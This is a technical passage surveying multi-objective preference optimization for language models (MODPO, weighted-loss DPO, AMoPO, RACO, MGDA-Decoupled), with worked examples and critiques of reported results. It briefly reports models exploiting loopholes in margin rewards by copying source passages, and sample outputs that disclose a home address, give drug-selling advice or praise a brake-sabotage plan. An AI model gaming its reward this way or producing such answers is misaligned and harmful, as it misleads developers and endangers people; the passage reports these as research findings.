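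Suppose we train with MODPO on the helpfulness comparisons, with the harmlessness reward as the margin, so that $m = 0.5\times(-1.39) = -0.69$ when A is the preferred answer. In the loss, $\sigma\big((z+0.69)/0.5\big)$ is the modeled probability that a labeler prefers A. The loss is smallest when this probability equals the observed 90%, which requires $(z+0.69)/0.5 = 2.20$, so $z = 0.405$. If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the trained model favors A by 1.5 to 1 with $\beta = 1$ and by about 58 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

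If we instead train on the harmlessness comparisons with helpfulness as the margin, the condition becomes $(z - 1.10)/0.5 = -1.39$, which also gives $z = 0.405$. In theory, then, it does not matter which objective supplies the pairs.

### Two training stages

In the first stage, margin reward modeling, the developer fits a reward model for each objective except $k$. In the second stage, the developer trains the language model with the MODPO loss, once for every weight vector of interest. Anything that assigns a number to an answer can serve as a margin reward. One example in the code that Zhou, Liu and colleagues released balances the quality of summaries against their length, using the summary's length as the margin reward.

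The change to an existing DPO program is small:

```python
z = beta * ((logp_pos - logp_neg) - (ref_pos - ref_neg))  # same as DPO
m = (scores_pos - scores_neg) @ w_others                  # new: the margin
loss = -logsigmoid((z - m) / w_k).mean()                  # DPO uses z alone
```

The variables ending in `pos` and `neg` refer to the preferred and rejected answers, and `scores` holds the margin rewards.

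In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. They trained a harmless model with ordinary DPO, used its implicit reward as the margin, and then trained on the helpfulness rankings at weights in steps of 0.2. The harmless model is also the solution for a helpfulness weight of zero, so it is one end of the front. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered questions from Wikipedia passages. Public reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness already existed, so the researchers skipped the first stage and trained on human judgments of overall quality.

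Sample answers illustrate what the weights do. When asked for the Secretary of State's home address, the model with a weight of 1 on helpfulness gave a name and a street address. At 0.4 it gave an office address, and at 0.1 it declined. The middle settings do not always produce a sensible compromise. When asked how to sell drugs, the model at 0.4 refused to explain how, but then recommended studying the local market and sales channels, advice that Zhou and colleagues call harmful.

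In the first stage, developers can train the margin reward models once for all weights, as Zhou and colleagues state, because the weights enter only when the loss takes a weighted sum of the rewards. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that MODPO requires separate reward models for different weight settings. The misunderstanding may come from Zhou and colleagues' description of each MODPO-trained language model as an implicit "collective reward model" for its weights. The developer does have to repeat the second stage for every weight vector, as in multi-objective PPO, but each repetition takes about as much compute as a DPO run.

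### The scale of the margin reward

In the two-answer example, if the harmlessness model ranks everything correctly but its scores are twice as large, the harmlessness gap is −2.77 instead of −1.39, and the margin is −1.39. The labels have not changed, so the minimum is where $(z + 1.39)/0.5 = 2.20$, which gives $z = -0.29$. The trained model now prefers B, although the weights and the harmlessness model's ranking accuracy are unchanged.

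Multiplying the margin reward by a factor $c$ has the same effect as changing the weights. With two objectives, the effective weight on objective $k$ becomes

$$\frac{w_k}{w_k + c\,(1-w_k)},$$

and $\beta$ shrinks or grows by the same denominator. The table shows the result for a stated weight of 0.5. The last column assumes $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability.

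| Scale factor $c$ | Effective helpfulness weight | Gap $z$ | Probability of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.17 | −2.37 | 9% |

The stated weights are therefore meaningful only if the rewards share a scale. In multi-objective PPO, a developer can rescale every reward before adding them, as in *Rewards-in-Context*. This is harder in MODPO because objective $k$ has no explicit reward to rescale. The labels set its scale in units of log-odds, and normalizing the margin rewards to a standard deviation of one does not convert them to those units. A developer could fit an ordinary reward model to the pairs for objective $k$, measure the spread of its scores, and rescale the margin rewards to match. This requires training one extra reward model only once.

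Rewards fitted to preference pairs share units, but equal weights may still not give the balance a developer wants. If labelers typically agree 95% of the time on which answer is safer and 75% of the time on which is more helpful, typical reward gaps are 2.94 and 1.10. At equal weights, safety then has nearly three times the influence, only because people find it easier to judge. In the question-answering experiment, even the units differ. The relevance and factuality models give +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, depending on whether it contains an error, and these numbers have no fixed relation to how often a person would prefer one answer to another.

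Reward scale also matters in other DPO-style methods. In MO-ODPO, the model writes two answers during training, a program labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred, and the model is trained on the pair with the DPO loss. Lee and colleagues note that unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most decides the label, so MO-ODPO rescales each reward by its lower and upper bounds. A small scale error often does no harm in MO-ODPO because only the order of the two answers enters the loss, whereas any change of scale in MODPO changes the target.

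Zhou and colleagues also suggest tuning the weights when the developer has one target preference in mind. This avoids the problem of scale, because the developer picks a model by its behavior rather than its nominal weights, but it requires training several models to find one.

### When the margin is itself a DPO model

In the safety experiment the margin reward is the implicit reward of a DPO-trained harmless model, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_{\text{harm}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Write $w$ for the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ for the weight on harmlessness. For a single answer, the quantity inside the sigmoid is then

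$$\frac{1}{w}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - (1-w)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{harm}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{\beta}{w}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\;\pi_{\text{harm}}^{\,1-w}}$$

This is plain DPO on the helpfulness pairs with a different strength and reference. The strength is $\beta/w$ instead of $\beta$, and the reference is a blend: the original reference model raised to the power $w$, times the harmless model raised to the power $1-w$. These blended probabilities do not sum to one, but the missing normalizing constant depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two answers. With more objectives, the blend contains one DPO model per margin objective, each raised to the power of its own weight, and the strength is $\beta/w_k$.

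The example can also be worked out with the blended reference. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the original reference give A and B equal odds. The harmless model's odds for A against B are 0.25 to 1, and at $w = 0.5$ the blend takes their square root, 0.5 to 1. DPO with strength 2 multiplies these odds by $e^{2.20/2} = 3$, which gives 1.5 to 1, as before. Doubling the scale of the margin changes the exponents in the blend to 0 and 1, so the reference becomes the harmless model alone. Tripling its odds gives 0.75 to 1, so B becomes more likely than A.

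The identity implies that the reference moves toward the harmless model as $w$ falls, and that the penalty for leaving it grows. At $w = 0.2$, the strength $\beta/w$ is 0.5 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.5 for $\beta = 0.5$. The helpfulness data can then make only modest changes to a model that is already harmless. The identity also lets a developer run MODPO with an unmodified DPO program, by supplying the blended log-probabilities as the reference's and setting the strength to $\beta/w$. Both frozen models need to score each answer only once, because the developer can reuse the stored values for every weight.

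The $\beta$ in the margin must be the one used to train the harmless model. If that model was trained with $\beta = 0.1$, multiplying the log ratio by 0.5 would make the margin reward five times too large.

### Small weights on the objective with pairs

The loss divides by zero at $w_k = 0$. Zhou and colleagues don't need to train at that weight in the safety experiment because the harmless model already covers it, and their lowest weight in the question-answering experiments with two objectives is 0.1.

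Weights close to zero are allowed, but they can make learning depend on a small share of the labels. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the target in the example is $z = 0.1\times2.20 - 0.9\times1.39 = -1.03$, so the model should move well toward B. Training starts at $z = 0$, where the margin is −1.25 for a label that prefers A, and the value inside the sigmoid is 12.5. The model already fits that label almost perfectly, so the label produces practically no update. For a label that prefers B, the value is −12.5 and the update is large. Nine out of ten labels prefer A, so all the movement toward B comes from the remaining tenth. In a dataset with one label per pair, most pairs of this kind would contribute practically nothing at the start, and the model would have to learn harmlessness from the few labeled the other way and from pairs on which the two objectives agree.

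Starting the second stage from the harmless model would avoid this. The value inside the sigmoid would then begin at −1.39 whatever the weight, and both kinds of label would have an effect. Zhou and colleagues started every safety run from the original Alpaca model. A developer who expects one objective to have a low weight can also train on the other objective's pairs, since the optimum is the same.

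### Randomly labeled pairs

MODPO needs preference pairs for at least one objective, and sometimes there are none, for instance when every objective is a rule or a classifier score. In that case, Zhou and colleagues add a dummy objective by taking pairs of answers from the reference model and labeling them by coin flip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, coin-flip labels imply that all answers to a prompt have the same reward, so adding this objective does not change which model is optimal. All the real objectives then go into the margin, and the dummy objective has a coefficient of 1, so dividing by its weight has no effect.

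Half of the random labels favor each answer, so the average loss for a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z-m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(m-z) = \log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{z-m}{2}\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{(z-m)^2}{8},$$

where the approximation holds for small differences. The minimum is at $z = m$. In other words, the labels drop out and the loss becomes a regression, which pulls the model's implicit reward gap toward the weighted reward gap. Zhou and colleagues point to the similarity with two regression losses that other groups proposed at about the same time. Including each pair in both orders gives the same average and removes the noise from the coin flips.

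The random version also works for a single objective with any numerical reward, and it handles a weight of zero on any objective. Unlike DPO, it requires a reward model or a rule for every objective, but training still needs no new text from the model and no value function.

Zhou and colleagues used MODPO to train on relevance, factuality and completeness together, at all ten weightings possible in steps of one third, and its front lay outside that of multi-objective PPO. The test was easier than it looks, because a model can improve factuality and completeness at once by copying passages from the supplied text. Some of their two-objective models did this at low weights on overall quality. Models trained on fixed answers can therefore still learn to exploit loopholes in the margin rewards if some answers in the data already do. A second three-objective test, with human preference in place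 of completeness, gave similar results.

### Ablations and training curves

Zhou and colleagues varied two design choices in the safety experiment, using labels from existing reward models instead of human labels. They swapped the roles of the two datasets, so that the margin came from helpfulness and the pairs from harmlessness. They also replaced the implicit margin reward with an explicit one, a linear layer on top of the reference model's internal representation of the answer. All variants performed similarly, and none dominated the others. The derivation predicts this for the swap, but the swap result is still the more useful finding because finite training could easily have favored one order. The evidence comes from one dataset, one 7-billion-parameter model, and two objectives with about the same amount of data. Which dataset supplies the margin may still affect the results for a developer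 with 50,000 pairs for one objective and 1,000 for another.

An explicit margin model takes less compute to run if it is small, while an implicit one provides a usable language model for the endpoint. Since neither gives better fronts, the choice can be based on compute and convenience.

To see whether the extra terms make DPO less stable, Zhou and colleagues plotted the share of training pairs that the MODPO and DPO losses classify correctly. Both rose steadily and reached similar levels. This is fair evidence of stability, but training accuracy cannot show whether the trade-off is right. At the minimum, the loss reproduces the observed preference rate for objective $k$ whatever the margin is, because training shifts $z$ to compensate. In the example, the fitted probability is 90% both with the correct margin, where the model favors A, and with the doubled one, where it favors B. A scale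 error therefore does not show up in these curves, and the developer has to measure the other objectives directly to find it.

### How far the equivalence with multi-objective PPO goes

Zhou and colleagues say MODPO is guaranteed to produce the same optimal solutions as multi-objective PPO. The derivation supports this for the exact optimum, provided the margin rewards are correct and the conditions for DPO's equivalence with RLHF hold. Wrong reward models hurt both methods, so the more interesting differences come from how well the preference pairs cover the possible answers and how flexible the network is.

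*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network is not flexible enough to represent the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward that the network can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best one.

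Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third answers. Labelers prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 5$ and a uniform starting point, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 27%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.94. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty directly, as RLHF does, lowers $\theta$ and raises the average reward to about 2.03. The labels in this example are clean and unlimited, so more data of the same kind would not help.

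With an implicit margin, MODPO is a form of DPO, so it has the same weakness. The blended reference may add to it, because one network of the same size may be unable to reproduce the product of two models' probabilities. Experiments would be needed to show how much this matters for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gopalan and colleagues found that their correction, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the loss, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO on language models.

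*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares the two routes when either the reward model or the language model is too weak. In one case it gives, DPO misses the best achievable model even with exact optimization, and collecting new pairs during training does not close the gap. A reward model only has to approximate the reward of a finished answer, while a DPO-trained model has to encode how each token affects the finished answer, combined with the reference model's probabilities. The paper uses this to explain why small reward models often work well in practice while a small DPO model may not. In MODPO, a small separate model can supply the margin, but the language model has to learn objective $k$ from the labels by itself. This suggests choosing the objective that is easiest to learn as $k$, though the ablation showed no difference.

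A stricter claim appears in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), which has a theorem that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} > -\frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

The condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected answer so strongly that even the optimal model ranks it higher. But if the labels occur in Bradley–Terry proportions and the model is flexible, the DPO loss is minimized exactly at the RLHF optimum for these pairs too. For example, if the reference model favors B over A by 9 to 1 and A's reward advantage is 0.405 with $\beta = 1$, both methods end at 6 to 1 in favor of B.

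The theorem is more relevant when training treats each label as certain. This can happen because many datasets have one label per pair and a large model can memorize them. The loss then keeps falling however large $z$ gets. In MODPO too, if the only label for a pair ranks A above B on helpfulness, the loss keeps pushing $z$ upward, and a margin of −0.69 weakens the push but never reverses it. The trade-off in the finished model then depends on when training stops as well as on the weights. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only results that lay on a front.

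### Later uses of MODPO

A different group, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), tested MODPO in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. GPT-5 played patients whose profiles came from a survey of people with mental health conditions, and ranked five answers to each of 2,379 requests for help. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the empathy pairs, with a margin from a separate RoBERTa reward model for safety. GPT-5 also judged the results, playing other patients from the survey. The table shows each model's average win rate against the other six models on 600 test questions.

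| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| DPO with a joint loss for both objectives | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| DPO soup | 52.5% | 58.4% |

MODPO matched the joint loss on safety and was significantly better on empathy. But each method had only one setting of the weights, so the joint loss might match MODPO on both objectives with a little more weight on empathy.

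Beikzadeh and colleagues also used MODPO with five and six objectives, more than the three that Zhou and colleagues had tried. Blinded clinicians preferred the six-objective model's answers to those of the untrained Mistral model on every criterion, but its advantage on safety was no longer statistically significant. The two-objective model had won 69.8% of direct comparisons on safety. The researchers attribute the change to training having to serve more objectives at once. This fits the formula, since the weights sum to one and six equal weights would cut safety's share from a half to a sixth. The scale of the reward gaps may also matter, because criteria that are easier to predict tend to get larger gaps, and the reward models' validation accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the criterion.

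*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses a variant of MODPO that applies the loss to each preference dataset in turn, with the remaining objectives as the margin, and puts randomly sampled weights in the prompt. This trains one model to respond to different weights, so the developer does not need a separate training run for each.

Later comparisons may use the label MODPO for a different method. The baseline of that name in *MetaAligner* (2024) is an implementation of Controllable DPO. It combines each answer's scores into one number using weights and preset target values, labels the answer with the higher number as preferred, and trains on the resulting pairs. This procedure has no margin, so its results are not evidence about the loss that Zhou and colleagues proposed.

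## Weighted sums of DPO losses and corrections for conflicting gradients

MODPO needs a reward score for every objective except the one that supplies the pairs. Weighted-loss DPO needs none. The developer computes the ordinary DPO loss on each objective's pairs, $\mathcal{D}_i$, multiplies it by that objective's preference weight, and trains on the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

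Zhou and colleagues used this method as a baseline, called DPO LW, and described its result as only an approximation of the best model for the weighted reward. The approximation can be poor because the weighted loss averages the labelers' probabilities rather than their rewards.

### What the weighted loss optimizes

Suppose every objective has labels on the same pair of answers, A and B, and labelers prefer A with probability $p_i$ when they judge objective $i$. Let $z$ be the difference in implicit reward between A and B. The expected loss on this pair is

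$$-\sum_i w_i\big[p_i \log\sigma(z) + (1-p_i)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big] = -\big[\bar p\log\sigma(z) + (1-\bar p)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big], \qquad \bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

This is the DPO loss for a single group of labelers who prefer A with probability $\bar p$, and its minimum is at $\sigma(z) = \bar p$. The target for the weighted reward is instead the weighted average of the log-odds, $z = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$.

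In the earlier example, labelers prefer A 90% of the time for helpfulness and 20% of the time for harmlessness. With equal weights the average probability is 0.55, so weighted-loss DPO gives a reward gap of 0.20, compared with 0.405 for the weighted reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the model trained with weighted-loss DPO favors A by 7 to 1, whereas the weighted reward would give 58 to 1. The table adds a mild case and one in which the two methods rank the answers differently.

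| Preference for A on each objective | Weights | Average probability | Gap from weighted loss | Gap from weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% and 20% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.405 |
| 99% and 30% | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.47 | −0.11 | +0.51 |

When probabilities are near 50%, log-odds rise almost in proportion to probability, so the methods agree. Near 0% or 100% they differ, because a move from 90% to 99%, for example, adds only 0.09 to a probability but 2.4 to a reward gap. In the last row, the first objective has a weight of 0.25, so it adds at most 0.25 to the average probability, and the other objective adds $0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.225$. The total therefore stays below 0.5 however strongly labelers prefer A on the first objective.

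This cap can be useful because it limits the influence of objectives that are easy to judge, although weighted-loss DPO then ignores how strong a preference is. In the earlier example, where agreement rates were 95% for safety and 75% for helpfulness, weighting the rewards equally gave safety nearly three times the influence of helpfulness. Averaging the probabilities gives safety only 1.8 times the influence, because 0.95 is 0.45 away from one half and 0.75 is 0.25 away.

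Tuning the weight and $\beta$ can remove part of the difference. At weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the weighted reward gives gaps of −0.49 for the 90%/20% pair and +0.51 for the 99%/30% pair. Weighted-loss DPO with a weight of 0.36 on the first objective gives −0.19 and +0.19, about 0.4 times the size, and a smaller $\beta$ restores the size. With many pairs, though, no single weight and $\beta$ will generally match all the gaps.

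With three or more answers to a prompt, the averaged probabilities may not fit any single set of rewards, and minimizing the loss then gives the closest fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to labels that mix several hidden contexts, such as different annotators, ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the sum of its chances of beating each alternative. The theorem also applies to weighted-loss DPO if the objective behind each label is treated as the hidden context and each objective's weight as its share of the labels.

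As a result, a third answer can reverse the order of the other two. For example, if an answer C is added to the 99%/30% pair, labelers might prefer A to C 91% of the time on the first objective and 22% on the second, and B to C 9% and 40% of the time. At weights of 0.25 and 0.75, B beats A with probability 0.53. But A beats C with probability 0.39 and B beats C with probability 0.32, so the Borda count, which sums each answer's win probabilities, is 0.87 for A and 0.85 for B. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the trained model's implicit reward is higher for A.

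All of this assumes that the objectives use the same response pairs. If helpfulness and safety labels cover different prompts, a sufficiently flexible model can fit each dataset separately, and the weights have no effect on the optimum. With different prompts, the weights matter only because the prompts share one network's parameters.

### AMoPO: weights from the model's own confidence

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, remove the reference model as well as the reward models. For each of $K$ dimensions, such as helpfulness or correctness, they insert the dimension's name and a score into the prompt, which gives a modified prompt $x_k$. The loss is

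$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x_k) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The average log-probability per token takes the place of the implicit reward, an idea from an earlier single-objective method called SimPO. Here $\beta$ is only a multiplier, since there is no reference model to stay close to.

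AMoPO avoids conflicting labels by using the same preferred and rejected answers in every term of the sum. If the preferred answer is the less correct one, the loss still raises its probability under the correctness prompt, and only the score in that prompt reflects this.

Liu and colleagues sample the weights $\alpha_k$ instead of having the user set them. For each dimension, they compute the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the answers' tokens under $x_k$, then draw a number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. A softmax over the $K$ numbers makes the weights positive and sum to one. Dimensions on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight.

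The effect is probably small. Means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give average weights of roughly 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Since the same answers appear under every prompt, the means likely differ by less than that, and random sampling accounts for most of the variation.

The experiments fit this reading at the smaller sizes. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2, with instruction-following scores added by GPT-4o, and compared sampled weights with fixed equal ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 58.5% with sampled weights and 57.6% with equal weights at 7 billion parameters, and 63.9% and 63.6% at 14 billion. Both differences are within sampling error. At 32 billion parameters the gain was larger, from 65.3% to 69.3%. The 14-billion-parameter model with equal weights already beat every other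 method in the comparison on this benchmark, including MODPO at 55.7%, so most of AMoPO's advantage at that size comes from other parts of the method.

These benchmarks measure overall quality at one setting, and Liu and colleagues found that helpfulness, correctness and instruction following improved together during training. The results therefore provide little evidence about trade-offs between competing objectives. However, Liu and colleagues describe the weighting step as replaceable, and Chen and colleagues list AMoPO as a method that accepts user weights, and they run it at several settings.

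### When gradients conflict

Training moves a model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s DPO loss. A small step against a direction $G$ changes that loss in proportion to $-g_i \cdot G$, so the loss falls if $g_i \cdot G$ is positive and rises if it is negative. Two objectives have conflicting gradients when $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative. A step against the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ can then lower one loss while raising the other.

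For example, let $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ in a model with two parameters. With equal weights, $g_0 = (1.5, 0.5)$. A small step along $-g_0$ lowers the first loss but raises the second, because $g_2 \cdot g_0 = -1$. A small step in a different direction could lower both.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for such a direction. It chooses non-negative coefficients $c_i$ that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

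$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\, g_i\Big\|$$

Among steps of equal length, a step along the shortest combination also gives the largest improvement on the objective that improves least. In the example, the coefficients are 0.23 and 0.77, and both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest combination is zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point, where no direction improves every objective.

MGDA takes no preference weights, so a developer cannot say which Pareto-critical point it should reach. It also progresses slowly when one gradient is short. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks, stays near the average gradient instead. Chen and colleagues replace the average with the preference-weighted gradient $g_0$, so that the update direction becomes

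$$G = \arg\max_{\|G - g_0\|\,\le\, c\|g_0\|}\;\min_i\; g_i \cdot G.$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the correction can move the update. With $c = 0$, the method is plain weighted-loss DPO. The table shows how much each loss changes per unit of step size in the example.

| Method | Direction $G$ | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | (1.50, 0.50) | −6.00 | +1.00 |
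| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | (1.05, 0.95) | −4.21 | +0.11 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | −3.76 | −0.12 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62 | −0.62 |

On a single conflicting pair, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no correction can produce a direction that helps both objectives. Such a direction must come from the other pairs in the batch, especially those on which the labels agree.

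### RACO's clipped CAGrad, step by step

Chen and colleagues presented RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives) at ICML 2026. It applies CAGrad to the DPO losses and uses the preference weights to limit the correction. Their toy example has two prompts with two answers each and one parameter per prompt. The objectives disagree on both prompts and have weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

1. Sample a batch of pairs and compute the DPO loss and gradient for each objective separately. In the example, $g_1 = (1, -1.76)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0.24)$.
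2. Compute the weighted gradient, $g_0 = 0.05\,g_1 + 0.95\,g_2 = (-0.90, 0.14)$.
3. Find non-negative coefficients $p_i$, summing to one, that minimize $G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This is the CAGrad problem rewritten with one unknown per objective, where the original has one per model parameter. The result is $p = (0.69, 0.31)$.
4. Clip each coefficient at the objective's preference weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, which gives $(0.05, 0.31)$.
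5. Combine the gradients with the clipped coefficients, $\tilde G_p = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i = (-0.26, -0.02)$.
6. Rescale $\tilde G_p$ to the length $c\,\|g_0\|$ and add it to $g_0$. If $\tilde G_p$ is zero, use $g_0$ alone.
7. Move the parameters a small step against the result.

The clipped coefficients no longer sum to one, but the rescaling in step 6 makes their total irrelevant. For two objectives, step 3 has a closed-form solution that uses only the inner products of the gradients.

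Without step 4, CAGrad would put a coefficient of 0.69 on an objective with a weight of 0.05. The correction would be $(0.39, -1.15)$, which points partly against the weighted gradient (cosine −0.46). After clipping, the cosine is 0.98. Clipping has no effect when CAGrad puts all its weight on one objective, as in the two-parameter example above, because shortening a single gradient does not change its direction.

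Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping gives a larger guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss per step than unclipped CAGrad. In their ablation on summaries, clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference near equal weights.

### RACO's results

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with weighted-loss DPO and AMoPO at weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 on the first objective. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts, and instruction-tuned and base versions of both Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. They set $c$ separately for each group of models, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models.

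RACO had the outermost front for quality against conciseness, but Chen and colleagues computed this front from 2,000 held-out pairs, not from generated summaries. For each objective, they averaged $\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)$ over the pairs. This "margin" is the probability that the model would write the preferred summary if it had to write one of the two.

On a conflicting pair, the quality margin and the conciseness margin sum to one for any model. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict, as in the full dataset, the two average margins sum to $0.6 + 0.8a$, where $a$ is the average margin on the pairs whose labels agree. A method can therefore raise the sum only by doing better on the agreeing 40%. At a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama, RACO was the only method to improve both margins, which is evidence that it learns more from the agreeing pairs, but not that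 the model writes better short summaries.

The other comparisons used scores of newly generated text. For quality against faithfulness, two small judge models rated summaries of 2,000 posts, and RACO's front was again further out, most clearly at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. On BeaverTails, the dataset's own reward models scored the answers. RACO generally reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, although at high harmlessness weights it lost a little harmlessness and gained a lot of helpfulness.

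GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's BeaverTails answers with those of the baselines, under instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, its win rate was at least 53% for every model and baseline. At lower helpfulness weights, several of its win rates were below 50%, mainly on the instruction-tuned Gemma. All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, up to rounding, which suggests that each is based on at most 166 comparisons and has a standard error of about four points. If so, roughly half the win rates are within two standard errors of 50%.

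In one example with Gemma base models, a user described a plan to break someone's bike brakes. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the AMoPO model called the plan great, the weighted-loss model advised against it but suggested that the other person might be new to bike maintenance, and the RACO model told the user not to do it because damaging property is illegal. Chen and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate their method, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur.

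### MGDA-Decoupled: coefficients from normalized gradients

Vári-Kakas and colleagues start from MGDA's weakness with short gradients. An objective that the model has nearly solved has a short gradient, so MGDA gives it most of the weight and training stalls. One existing remedy scales every gradient to length one, but then a nearly solved objective counts as much as an unsolved one. MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss when it computes the coefficients, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients:

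$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad G = \sum_i c_i\, g_i$$

An objective gets a larger coefficient when its gradient is small relative to its loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues interpret the ratio $\mathcal{L}_i/\|g_i\|$ as an estimate of the distance to the objective's optimum, so the method prioritizes objectives that seem far from their optima.

The estimate assumes that the lowest possible loss is about zero, which is rarely true of DPO losses. If labelers agree only 75% of the time on an objective, its loss cannot fall below 0.56 on unseen comparisons. Near that floor the gradient vanishes while the loss stays high, so the method keeps concentrating on the noisy objective even though the model has little left to learn from it.

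Using different gradients in the two steps also removes MGDA's guarantee that every loss falls. In the earlier example, if the first loss is twice the second, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6, and the update direction is $(1.0, 0.6)$, which raises the second loss. All DPO losses start at 0.69 because training begins with a copy of the reference model, so the problem can appear only once the losses differ.

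On a two-parameter test problem, MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum of the two losses in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal weights. Ordinary MGDA never reached it. The problem suits MGDA-Decoupled because both losses fall to zero at the same point.

The gains with language models were small. The table extends the UltraFeedback comparison described earlier, in which Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained for one epoch and used GPT-4o as the judge. It shows how many points each method added to the starting model's overall net win rate (wins minus losses).

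| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| Equal weights | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| DPO on summed scores | +0.8 | +1.8 |

On Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled improved significantly on the starting model, but its net win rate on the individual objectives was only 0.3 to 0.7 points above that of equal weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues conclude from its lead on every objective that it comes closer to the Pareto front. However, the significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, and a net win rate over 15,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, ignoring that the methods share prompts. The lead is consistent across two models but too small to confirm that conclusion.

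UltraFeedback may also be a weak test, because its objectives often agree. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives oppose each other, as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

### Choosing which objective to label next

RACO and MGDA-Decoupled assume a label for every objective, and labeling costs grow with each added objective. OGC-DPO (Vu et al.) chooses the labels and trains on them using RACO's clipped update with equal weights.

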